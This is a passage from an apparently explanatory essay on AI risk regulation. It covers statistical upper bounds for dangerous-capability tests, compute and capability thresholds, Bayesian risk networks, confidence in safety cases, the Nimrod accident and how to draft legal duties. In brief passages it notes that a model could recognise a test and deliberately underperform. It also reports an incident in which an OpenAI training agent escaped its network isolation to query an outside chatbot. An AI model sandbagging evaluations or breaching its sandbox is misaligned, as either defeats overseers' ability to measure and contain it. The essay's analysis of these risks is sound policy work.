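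Giving a number doesn't remove the problem either. Parker describes an older reply to Jeffrey that probability estimates are themselves uncertain, so anyone who offers one has judged the remaining error tolerable. The report on a prominent set of 2009 climate projections advised users to rely on its probabilities only between the 10% and 90% levels. Elsewhere, it acknowledged leaving out some significant sources of uncertainty. Parker thinks experts sometimes publish estimates that they would not fully accept as their own.

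Values can affect evidence before anyone calculates a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heather Douglas studied experiments in which scientists exposed rats to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous. Classifying doubtful samples as cancerous risked needless regulation, while classifying them as benign risked leaving people exposed. Graders in an AI trial face a similar choice when they decide whether a novice who half-completes a dangerous procedure has succeeded.

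Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good aim for the last step. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that it is achievable when scientists' methods add little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate their report. AI assessments often fail both conditions. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, argues that scientists who only hedge may be leaving to others a judgement they ought to make. A panel can instead give its best judgement with a range and list the choices that pushed the result up or down. The regulator should then set the cost ratio, because the public can hold regulators to account for it.

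### One test result under four rules

A regulator can account for uncertainty in four parts of a rule: the limit, the statistic that officials compare with it, a safety margin, and the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. These choices can reverse the result of a test.

Suppose a regulator wants a model's success rate on a dangerous task to be below 1%. Testers run 60 independent attempts, and all of them fail. Their best estimate of the success rate is 0%, but a model with a small chance of success could easily fail 60 times in a row. If the true rate were 4.9%, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be 0.951⁶⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 4.9%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

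| Rule | Result after 0 successes in 60 attempts |
|---|---|
| The best estimate must be below 1% | Pass, because the estimate is 0% |
| The 95% upper bound must be below 1% | Fail, because the bound is 4.9% |
| The upper bound must be below 5%, half the rate at which the regulator expects serious harm | Pass, narrowly |
| The model passes unless the regulator can show that the rate is above 1% | Pass, because the data cannot show this |

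To get the upper bound down to 1%, testers need enough attempts that a model with a 1% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This takes 299 attempts without a success, from solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05. When there are no successes, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. With 1 success in 300 attempts, the upper bound is about 1.6%, and testers would need 473 attempts in total, with no further successes, to get it down to 1%.

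Running 300 attempts is much cheaper with software than with people. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 77 people in its AI group. To get this kind of assurance about novices, a regulator would need a group almost four times as large in which nobody succeeded. That makes a 1% upper bound unrealistic for some dangers.

The limit also has to reflect how often people will attempt the task, since success can become likely over many attempts even if each one has a small chance of working. A limit that is safe for a task few people will try may be too high for one that criminals can automate.

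Gasiola and colleagues worried that developers would have a reason to collect little data. Comparing the upper bound with the limit removes that reason. If a rule uses the best estimate, 5 failures in 5 attempts are treated the same as 500 in 500, even though the upper bound on the success rate after only 5 failures is about 45%. Placing the burden of proof on the regulator gives developers a reason to test less, because every missing test then helps them.

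Regulators can add caution in several places without noticing. If they require an upper bound below 1% and then add a tenfold margin, the developer must show a rate below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. That much caution may be right for a catastrophic harm, but regulators should choose it deliberately. Like METR's confidence intervals, the upper bound covers only sampling error.

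### Nuclear plants and chemicals

Nuclear regulators use both averages and upper bounds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. When an operator wants to change a plant's licence, the commission's guidance is to compare the mean estimate of risk with numerical guidelines and have the operator examine the uncertainty as well.

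For some physical limits, the commission requires more assurance than a mean provides. If a reactor loses its coolant, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). An operator that uses a realistic simulation must show a high probability of staying under the limit. Engineers often run the simulation 59 times with randomly varied inputs and compare the highest temperature with the limit. If at least 5% of all possible runs exceeded the limit, the chance that all 59 would stay below it would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The calculation is almost the same as the one for the AI model's 60 failed attempts.

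Chemical regulators usually have less information about how harm occurs, so they rely more on safety margins. They often start with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. A starting dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day becomes a human limit of 0.5. For pesticides in food, a 1996 American law adds another factor of 10 to protect children unless reliable data support a different margin. That would reduce the limit to 0.05 and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants a higher one.

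The factors of 10 are easy to apply when there is little data, but nobody can calculate the remaining risk from them. Nuclear estimates give a probability, but only for accidents that engineers thought to include. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactor cores melted after a tsunami higher than the plant's designers had allowed for.

The evidence about AI is closer to the evidence about a new chemical than to the evidence about a reactor, since there are few failure records and no accepted model of how harm occurs. But AI regulators can't simply copy the margins used for chemicals, because a tenth of an ability to plan a cyberattack has no clear meaning the way a tenth of a dose does. They can apply a margin to computing power, a test score or the time before the next test, but they still have to show that the margin relates to the danger.

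### Training compute as a first screen

The amount of computing used to train a model is an attractive basis for a threshold because developers can calculate it before training ends. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets it at 10²⁶, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Neither number is an estimate of the probability of harm. Developers have learned to train more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a model below a threshold today may be more capable than one that was above it two years ago.

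The European threshold is rebuttable, which allows for this weakness. A model above it is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties, but its provider can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The threshold therefore determines who has to make the argument. This suits a rough proxy, because new evidence about a particular model can correct its classification. California's threshold is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so a developer can't escape it by showing that its model is harmless. This threshold is more predictable, but legislators have to change the definition to correct its errors.

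Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". The error-cost formula helps show when an imperfect threshold is acceptable. If crossing the threshold means only that a developer must test a model and document the results, a false alarm does fairly little harm, so the threshold can be low, and computing power is a sensible way to choose which models to examine. If crossing it meant a ban, computing power would be much too crude a proxy, because it is a poor indicator of which models are dangerous.

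### Capability thresholds

That closer look usually involves a capability threshold, a description of a model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the cyberattack thresholds that developers had published by 2025.

| Developer | What crosses the threshold | What the wording leaves open |
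|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and use of relevant security flaws | How hardened, and how often it must succeed |
| Google | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | How much uplift |
| Magic | Cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold | How certain the estimate must be |
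| Meta | Finding and exploiting flaws that would take expert teams a month or more on average | How reliable "reliable" exploitation is |

Magic's and Meta's numbers make their thresholds easier to test, but none of the four gives a probability. An earlier OpenAI draft also included a number, a more than twofold increase in productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later removed it. Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

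They criticise developers for treating these thresholds as yes-or-no points, so that a model counts as risky just above one and safe just below it. A legal duty must either apply or not, but the test for whether it applies can include the uncertainty. If the duty applies when a model can automate an attack, someone has to declare that the model can or can't. Applying the duty when the probability of that capability is above 5% still gives a clear result, and also covers cases where the evidence is weak.

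Another problem is the baseline many developers use, which is the danger from AI that is already available. If each model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, ten releases can multiply the danger by about 2.6, although no single increase looks large. Jackson and colleagues warn that such comparisons can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Comparing new models with what people could do without AI would avoid this. Comparison with existing AI is still useful, because withholding one model achieves little if an equally capable one is free to download.

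### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Developers have sometimes added safeguards without concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring these protections, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies made these decisions under the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

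These decisions put the burden of proof on the developer, and the error-cost formula supports them if the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm. If leaving out needed safeguards is 99 times as bad as adding unneeded ones, a developer should add them whenever the probability that they are needed is above 1%, long before it has proof. But a "cannot rule out" rule also needs to state how small a probability counts as ruled out, because no finite number of failed attempts brings the upper bound on that probability to zero. Without that number, the rule could be read strictly enough to cover every model, or loosely enough to let the developer stop testing whenever it liked.

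The right probability threshold also depends on which precaution the developer is considering. Suppose the harm would cost 100, filters cost 1 and prevent 80% of it, and cancelling the release costs 20 and prevents all of it. Filters are worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 1/80, or 1.25%. Cancelling costs 19 more than filters and prevents an additional 20 in harm, so it is worthwhile only above 95%. If filters prevent just 20% of the harm, cancelling prevents an additional 80, and its threshold falls to about 24%. So a developer that can't rule out a capability also needs to know how well its safeguards work before it can decide whether to release the model.

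A precautionary label can also mislead people who see only the label. "High" could mean that testers saw the model do something dangerous, or only that they couldn't rule it out. A regulator might treat both cases the same today, but would want better safeguards in the first and further tests in the second. Developers could preserve the difference with a label such as "treated as High; capability not demonstrated".

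### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the harm itself rather than the capability, which causes harm only if somebody uses it and defences fail. For example, it might state how much an AI system may add to the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the latter. They wanted regulators to explore risk thresholds too, since companies are not the best judges of how much risk the public should bear.

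Some developers have defined only part of a risk threshold, specifying the severity of an event but not its probability. According to Jackson and colleagues, xAI's 2025 framework describes catastrophic misuse as an event that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That leaves open whether a one-in-a-million chance of such an event is acceptable.

Jackson and colleagues propose calculating the missing probability with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain factors and shows how each affects the others. Analysts give every factor a probability, and new evidence about one factor changes the results for those connected to it. An invented network with three factors shows how this works:

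1. Analysts think there is a 20% chance that a model can automate a certain attack. If it can, they put the chance of a serious attack within a year at 5%. Ignoring other causes, the risk is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%.
2. They run a test that a capable model passes 90% of the time and an incapable one passes 10% of the time.
3. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, and the risk rises to 3.5%.
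4. If the model fails, the chance that it is capable falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%, and the risk falls to 0.14%.

If the risk threshold is 2%, the model's risk is below it before the test and above it after a pass. Anyone who disagrees can change the number they dispute and recalculate. If the chance of an attack were 2% instead of 5%, the risk after a pass would be 1.4%, and the duty would not apply.

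The network can also account for how confident experts are. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as data from an imaginary sample, which is larger when the expert is more confident. Suppose an expert thinks a certain kind of attack succeeds 20% of the time, and investigators then record 3 successes in 30 real attacks. If the expert's opinion counts as 10 cases, the combined estimate is (2 + 3)/(10 + 30), or 12.5%. If it counts as 100 cases, the estimate is (20 + 3)/(100 + 30), or about 18%. The expert's confidence therefore changes the number that officials compare with the threshold, whereas a confidence grade in a climate summary may have no effect on the final decision. The drawback is that an overconfident expert gains influence.

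The method is promising for cyberattacks, where organisations already collect incident data, but it isn't ready to be the sole basis for legal duties. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are often missing and that simple networks can leave out partial successes. Security companies may also overstate threats to sell their products. A network built on such inputs can produce a figure like 3.5% that looks far more certain than it is. For now, regulators could use the method to identify which missing measurement would most change a decision, and require developers to make that measurement.

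Even a perfect network could not show whether 2% is the right limit. Jackson and colleagues note that most people whom an AI-enabled attack might harm have no say in the model's release. A patient who sets a 20% threshold for a biopsy bears the consequences of both false alarms and misses. A developer that sets its own risk threshold bears the consequences of every false alarm, but other people bear much of the harm from a miss, so the developer has a reason to set the threshold too high.

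## Confidence in safety cases

A regulator can use a threshold to identify models that need a closer look, then ask for a safety case. Suppose a rule bars developers from releasing any model that scores above 60% on test T until the regulator accepts a safety case for it. If Model M scores 68%, the regulator has to judge its safety case, a long argument in which doubts are easier to hide than in a test score.

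Safety cases are older than AI regulation. In the 1970s a British committee on workplace safety observed that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that many soon went out of date. Britain therefore began requiring operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes how the approach spread to offshore oil and gas, railways, defence and some medical devices.

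### The parts of a safety case

The top claim is the statement that the developer wants the regulator to accept. For Model M, it might be that the model will not give novices substantial help with procedure X during the next year, if people can use it only through the developer's servers. Five sub-claims support it:

1. The filters block almost all requests for help with X.
2. The few answers that get through are not enough for a novice to succeed.
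3. When someone finds a new way around the filters, the developer closes it within a week.
4. Nobody outside the company can copy the weights and run M without filters.
5. The public uses the same version that the developer tested.

| Part | In the case for Model M | Where the uncertainty sits |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | No substantial help with X for a year | Unclear words, such as "novice" |
| Sub-claims | The five statements above | Each may be false, and one cause may make several false |
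| Evidence | Testers sent 2,000 disguised requests and got six useful answers; 40 novices tried X with those answers and all failed | Small samples, and tests that differ from real misuse |
| Reasoning | If all five sub-claims are true, so is the top claim | A missing sixth sub-claim |
| Assumptions | Criminals are no more skilled than the testers | May be false now, or become false after release |
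| Known objections | The testers wrote only in English | The reply may be weak, and nobody may have thought of the worst objection |

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates what a test measured from what the measurement means. If testers report that six of 2,000 requests got a useful answer, few people would dispute the count. The claim that "the filters block almost all requests" is an interpretation, and it fails if criminals try harder than the testers did.

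Assessors can update their confidence in the interpretation as in the Bayesian network for cyberattacks. If good filters would do this well in the test 90% of the time and poor ones 30% of the time, an assessor who was 50% confident that the filters were good should become 75% confident.

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability are hard to support with test results. A model that recognises the test and holds back would fail just as an incapable model would, so failure is little evidence that the model is incapable.

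### Five sub-claims at 95%

Suppose the assessors are 95% confident in each of M's five sub-claims. The argument works only if all five are true. If they are independent, the probability of that is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

If a safety case depends on five sub-claims, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is at least 75%, even if they aren't independent. It is lowest when no two sub-claims can be false together, because their 5% chances of being false then add up to 25%. It is highest, at 95%, when the sub-claims can only be false all together.

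Confidence in the overall claim is much lower when the sub-claims are weaker or more numerous. Five sub-claims at 80% confidence give 33% if they are independent, and anything from 0% to 80% if nobody knows how they depend on each other. Twenty sub-claims at 95% give 36% if independent, and possibly as little as 0% if their dependence is unknown. Graydon and Holloway point out that a full argument might contain thousands of reasoning steps and references to evidence.

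The calculation also assumes that the five sub-claims are enough to establish the main claim. But M might help a novice indirectly by writing a program that plans procedure X, which no sub-claim covers. If the assessors are 90% confident that the argument is complete, the figure for independent sub-claims falls from 77% to 70%. Without any assumption about dependence, the lower limit falls from 75% to 65% and the upper limit from 95% to 90%.

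These figures give the chance that the argument works, but M may be harmless even if it doesn't. For example, a hole in the filters does no damage if nobody finds it. So 65% is a lower limit on confidence in the top claim, and it would be wrong to tell a minister that M has a 35% chance of helping someone make a weapon. But the developer shouldn't claim more than 65% confidence without giving a reason.

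A safety case usually states each sub-claim as a plain sentence with evidence beneath it, which hides how doubts about the sub-claims add up. A reader who finds every sentence acceptable will tend to accept the conclusion, because in ordinary logic true premises give a true conclusion. But if the reader is only 95% confident in each of five sub-claims, treating them all as certain ignores the combined doubt. The people who write safety cases also have a reason to sound certain, since common definitions require the argument to be "compelling".

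### Ways to express confidence

The table shows how assessors might express their confidence in the first sub-claim, about M's filters, in four different ways.

| Method | Invented statement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian probability | The sub-claim is 80% probable | One number can't show how much evidence there is |
| Belief function | 70% for, 5% against, 25% uncommitted | The rules for combining statements are hard to check |
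| Conservative bound | At least 70% probable | The bound quickly becomes too low to be useful |
| Search for defeaters | Nine objections found, seven answered, two open | Nobody can count the objections that people missed |

Many of the proposed methods use Bayesian networks to express confidence as a probability. A probability is easy to compare with a threshold, but 50% could reflect strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all.

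Belief functions, developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, distinguish those two situations. Strong evidence on both sides might give 50% for, 50% against and nothing uncommitted, while no evidence would leave 100% uncommitted. The statement in the table implies a probability between 70% and 95%, depending on how much of the uncommitted 25% counts in favor. Climate assessments similarly separate likelihood from confidence, but belief functions give numbers for both.

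A conservative bound, such as the 75% for five sub-claims, suits a regulator who doesn't trust the developer's assumptions about independence. It reflects what isn't known, but for a long argument it is often zero and so doesn't help with the decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby mainly assess confidence qualitatively. In their framework, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), it depends on how many potential defeaters the assessors have considered and dealt with, and how severe these were. A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. It can rebut a claim, for example if a student gets full instructions for X by asking M for a poem, or undercut the link between evidence and claim, as the objection about English-only testing does. Assessors have to answer every defeater or show that the remaining doubt poses negligible risk. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed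 ASP* (2024) describes how they also write counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion, to reduce the tendency to look only for support.

The target standard is that no credible new information would change the verdict. That is realistic for a braking system whose designers understand it almost completely. For an AI model, such information arrives every month, so a developer could meet the standard only briefly, if at all. A count of answered defeaters (objections to the safety case) is also easy to inflate with trivial ones. A regulator learns more from reading two open objections than from knowing that the developer answered seven others.

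### Graydon and Holloway's tests

Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related theories, and one used weighted averages. Where a method had a suitable published example, they reproduced it, then changed the inputs to see whether the output still made sense. They found implausible results for nine methods. They couldn't test the other three this way because two had no worked example and the third's example was unsuitable. A journal version appeared in 2017.

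One belief-function method combined the evidence on 21 hazards and gave a score of 0.801 out of 1 to the claim that engineers had dealt with all of them. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence on one hazard very bad, the score fell only to 0.765, and the method still rated the argument acceptable because the good evidence on the other hazards outweighed the bad. They then relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.079.

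A Bayesian method had the opposite problem of barely reacting to an input that should have been decisive. When confidence that engineers had found all the hazards fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Another method rated a list of hazards partly on whether there was information about the staff's competence, so two engineers with a long, well-documented record of incompetence could earn it a very high score.

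A few strange results don't prove that a method usually fails, but its supporters need evidence that it usually works, and Graydon and Holloway found little. Only two methods had any empirical assessment, one through an experiment with 31 students and the other through a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation. The experiment used the students' answers both to set up the method and to test it. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody could justify relying on these methods to decide which critical systems to put into service.

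### The replies

Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of the criticism. They used to recommend the two calculations that give 77% and 75% for five sub-claims, but no longer do so for general use, because the result is always low for a long argument and hardly depends on what the argument says. They now choose a formula according to why the argument has several sub-claims:

- If every step in a chain must succeed, the old calculations are still right.
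- If two independent methods check the same thing, assessors multiply the doubts. Confidence of 95% from testing and 90% from analysing the code leaves a doubt of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.
- If each sub-claim covers a different hazard, assessors take an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby state that their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This is convincing for the relabelled hazards, because merging 19 hazards also merges their shares of the risk and leaves the average unchanged. However, the average can still hide strong evidence of a problem with one hazard. With 21 equally weighted hazards, cutting confidence in one from 80% to 5% lowers the result by less than four points. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by having assessors calculate a number only after they have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters, so the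 bad evidence should have stopped the case earlier. The qualitative search is therefore more important than the formula.

One of their examples also gives an odd result. They multiply the combined 99.5% confidence from testing and code analysis by 90% confidence that the two methods are independent enough. This gives 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although a second check can't make the first one worse. Their formula for overlapping evidence would give at least 95% here. An assessor who applied the method mechanically could therefore penalise a developer for doing extra work.

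Bloomfield and Rushby give an example for each side of the wider dispute over whether numbers make decisions better or worse. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers had serious doubts about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

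Numbers are most useful to a regulator for finding the weak points of an argument. If confidence in M's filters is 80% and confidence in everything else is 99%, the developer should work on the filters next. That would still be true if the 80% should have been 70%. A rule that accepted any case above 90% would depend on a precision that nobody has shown these methods to have.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

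*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers can already write rudimentary safety cases from their safety frameworks, but will probably need research breakthroughs to write them for future systems. It's hard to predict how a model will cause harm when its inner workings are opaque and people can use it for almost anything. The paper also leaves open when developers should update a case after release.

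*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises later research for neglecting that question. Engineers in other industries use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, but work on AI alignment has rarely used one this way. This matters a great deal for misuse, because people trying to misuse a model keep learning after the developer finishes testing it.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that before making any argument, engineers draw a boundary around the system and specify the conditions in which it will operate. If they draw the boundary too tightly, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. For M, someone must decide whether the boundary includes a program that a customer builds around the model. Long adds that safety engineers usually consider harm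 from intended use, not from people trying to cause it. The record of safety cases for trains therefore gives little reason for confidence in a case about misuse.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model can't give meaningful help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to quantify confidence, but trying to do so improved the case. They also propose a way to decide which defeaters, or objections to the case, to investigate first, since a developer could look for objections indefinitely.

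To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models carry out a Delphi exercise, in which panel members give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. The process is transparent because anyone can read the exchange and run it again. But agreement among language models is weak evidence of accuracy, because they may share the same mistakes. As Graydon and Holloway warn, a method that always reports medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable without measuring anything.

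OpenAI began adopting safety cases in the autumn of 2026, after its agents broke into outside systems in July. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, the company called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. On 18 November it introduced them as part of its risk management in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one safety review before staff can use it for ordinary work and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

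The September guidelines deal with doubt more directly than most safety frameworks. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague of the people who wrote the safety case must write a dissent report that looks for flaws and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check the case, and the company needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem might invalidate it.

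A second estimate is valuable because a gap between the two shows how much the estimates depend on judgement. The dissenter still works for the company, though, and may hesitate to delay an important launch. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so there was no record yet of a dissent report stopping a run.

An incident that September shows how an assumption can fail. During a training task, an OpenAI agent whose environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet got limited access through a badly configured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's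 output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and it gives that order automatically when it detects internet access. For other problems, a safety case that cited the 35 seconds would also need evidence of how long people take to notice the problem and give the order.

### The Nimrod safety case

People can comply with a rule that requires a safety case without thinking about safety. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and published the Nimrod Review in 2009.

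The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that it had missed the danger of fuel leaking onto a very hot pipe, and that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. Many of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

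BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but it presented the work to the Ministry of Defence as complete without revealing the scale of these gaps. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, supported the sign-off without properly checking BAE's work. The "open" and "unclassified" labels were in the files, but the people who accepted the conclusion hadn't read them.

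One accident can't show how often safety cases fail, and investigators who know the outcome find warnings more easily than engineers do beforehand. But the review shows that an independent adviser and a required document weren't enough. The British had introduced safety cases partly to stop people complying without thinking, but people came to produce safety cases without thinking too.

AI companies may have a similar problem. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports Robinson's view that rushing from one launch to the next left too little time for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is one former employee's account, and launch reports aren't full safety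 cases, but a company that rushes its launch reports could easily rush its safety cases too.

### What the regulator should receive

A regulator who receives only "M is safe enough to release" is in the same position as the officials who accepted the Nimrod safety case. The developer should put four more things on the first page, where a busy official will see them.

| Item | Invented entry for Model M |
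|---|---|
| Confidence | The argument works with a probability of 65–90%, depending on how the doubts overlap. The largest single doubt is whether it covers every way M could help. |
| Assumptions | Criminals are no more skilled than our testers. We compare their methods with real attempts every month. |
| Strongest objections | We tested the filters only in English. Our internal critic thinks this alone could make sub-claim 1 false and puts its probability at 75%, not 95%. |
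| Lapse conditions | The case lapses after six months, or at once if M gains a new tool, anyone copies its weights, or a way around the filters stays open for more than a week. |

The confidence entry needs the range, the reason for it and the weakest part of the argument, because "high" alone would have the same faults as a developer's "low" risk rating. The regulator must also avoid penalising candour. If it rejects M at 65–90% and accepts a rival whose developer reports 99% without explaining how it reached that figure, the next developer will report 99% too. The regulator should compare how well each figure holds up under questioning, then decide how much doubt it can tolerate for that kind of harm.

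Each assumption should come with a way to check whether it is still true. For example, a developer can't rely on the assumption that "criminals are no more skilled than our testers" unless somebody looks at what criminals are doing. The strongest objections should appear in the critic's own words, since the developer has a reason to choose objections that it can answer. Some objections will describe working attacks, which the developer can give to the regulator in confidence and leave out of the public version.

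Lapse conditions keep people from relying on a conclusion after its evidence is out of date. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that someone finds a way around M's filters that the developer can't close within a week. Confidence in the third sub-claim then falls from 95% at release to 0.95 × 0.97¹², or about 66%, after a year, even if the model and the document haven't changed. An expiry date accounts for this gradual loss, while the listed events cover sudden drops in confidence.

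When a case lapses, M may still be safe, but the developer no longer has an accepted argument that it is. The developer should therefore say in advance what it will do then, such as blocking all questions about laboratory procedures until the regulator accepts a new case. If it had released M's weights, it could not enforce such a block, and the original argument would have to hold for as long as anyone kept a copy.

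## Writing legal duties that keep uncertainty in view

A regulator who wants developers to state ranges, assumptions and lapse conditions has to write that requirement into law, and lawyers have a good reason to resist it. A penalty is fair only if people could have known beforehand whether they were complying. Words of degree such as "likely" prevent this, because two careful developers can study the same test results and disagree about whether they apply. Qualifiers have the same problem, so drafters should leave them in the scientific report and put only plain commands in the rule.

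### Uncertain wording and vague wording

Developers should have fair notice of whether a law covers them. California's legislators recognised this in SB 53, their 2025 law on the most advanced AI models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and in doing so must consider whether developers can tell that the law covers them "before beginning to train or deploy" a model.

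But legislators don't apply the principle strictly. The same law covers "foreseeable and material" risks and excuses a wrong statement that was "reasonable under the circumstances". Careful people can disagree about those words too. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the consequences of a mistake. A developer who misjudges a vague reporting duty can usually correct the report, but may have to withdraw a product after misjudging a vague ban.

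The premise that qualifiers prevent people from knowing whether they comply is weaker, because a rule can account for uncertainty without being vague. A duty to "take appropriate precautions" is vague even when everyone knows the facts. A rule requiring the 95% upper bound on a model's success rate to be below 5% allows for uncertainty about the model, but anyone with the test results can calculate whether the model complies.

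If a qualifier would make a command unclear, drafters can put it in another part of the rule. Both versions of the duty below are invented. The first has the qualifiers in the command itself:

> A developer must take appropriate precautions if its model is likely (medium confidence) to give novices substantial help with a dangerous laboratory procedure.

The second keeps the required conduct definite.

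| Part | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | This duty applies to every model that does not qualify for exemption under the annex. |
| Conduct | The developer must run an approved filter on every request from the public. |
| Report | The developer must publish the number of attempts and successes, the 95% upper bound, and the instructions, tools and computing time it gave the model. |
| Reasons | The regulator considers it likely (66–100%, medium confidence) that models without an exemption help novices. It made the exemption hard to get because the test is a poor guide to laboratory work. |
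| Review | The regulator must review the annex every 12 months. The duty stays in force during the review. |

The annex could account for statistical uncertainty by listing three test plans that need no interpretation. The developer would register one of them before testing begins, and the model would be exempt if it completed a dangerous test task no more often than that plan allows.

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of exemption if the true success rate is 5% | Chance if it is 1% |
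|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 87% |

All three plans are equally strict with a model that succeeds 5% of the time. A developer with a safer model has a reason to test more, because extra tests make a false alarm less likely.

This answers most of the objection, but not all of it. The developer can't know whether the duty applies until after testing, when it has already paid for training. With the shortest plan, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has only slightly more than a 50% chance of exemption. Developers who need to know earlier would have to rely on a cruder trigger, such as training compute. It is harder to define precisely what the report must contain than when the duty applies. If the law required developers to disclose "all important assumptions", they could never be sure they had listed them all, so the invented version names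 three things they must disclose.

People could also overlook a qualifier that is moved into the reasons, as readers of the Dutch emissions order can overlook the range behind "at least 25%". Keeping the reasons in the same document as the rule helps, especially if they affect how people interpret it. Under an introductory clause in an EU code for AI developers, for example, readers should resolve doubts about the code's list of risks by considering the probability and severity of harm.

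Some experimental evidence supports keeping the command definite. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites games in which players must together invest enough to avoid a climate disaster. When players don't know where the danger point is, cooperation collapses, even among those who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. An AI developer that is unsure how much caution is enough may likewise doubt that its rivals will take any. These games are only a rough model of an industry, but they suggest that a regulator can be open about uncertain evidence and still tell everyone exactly what to do.

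### How much evidence should come first

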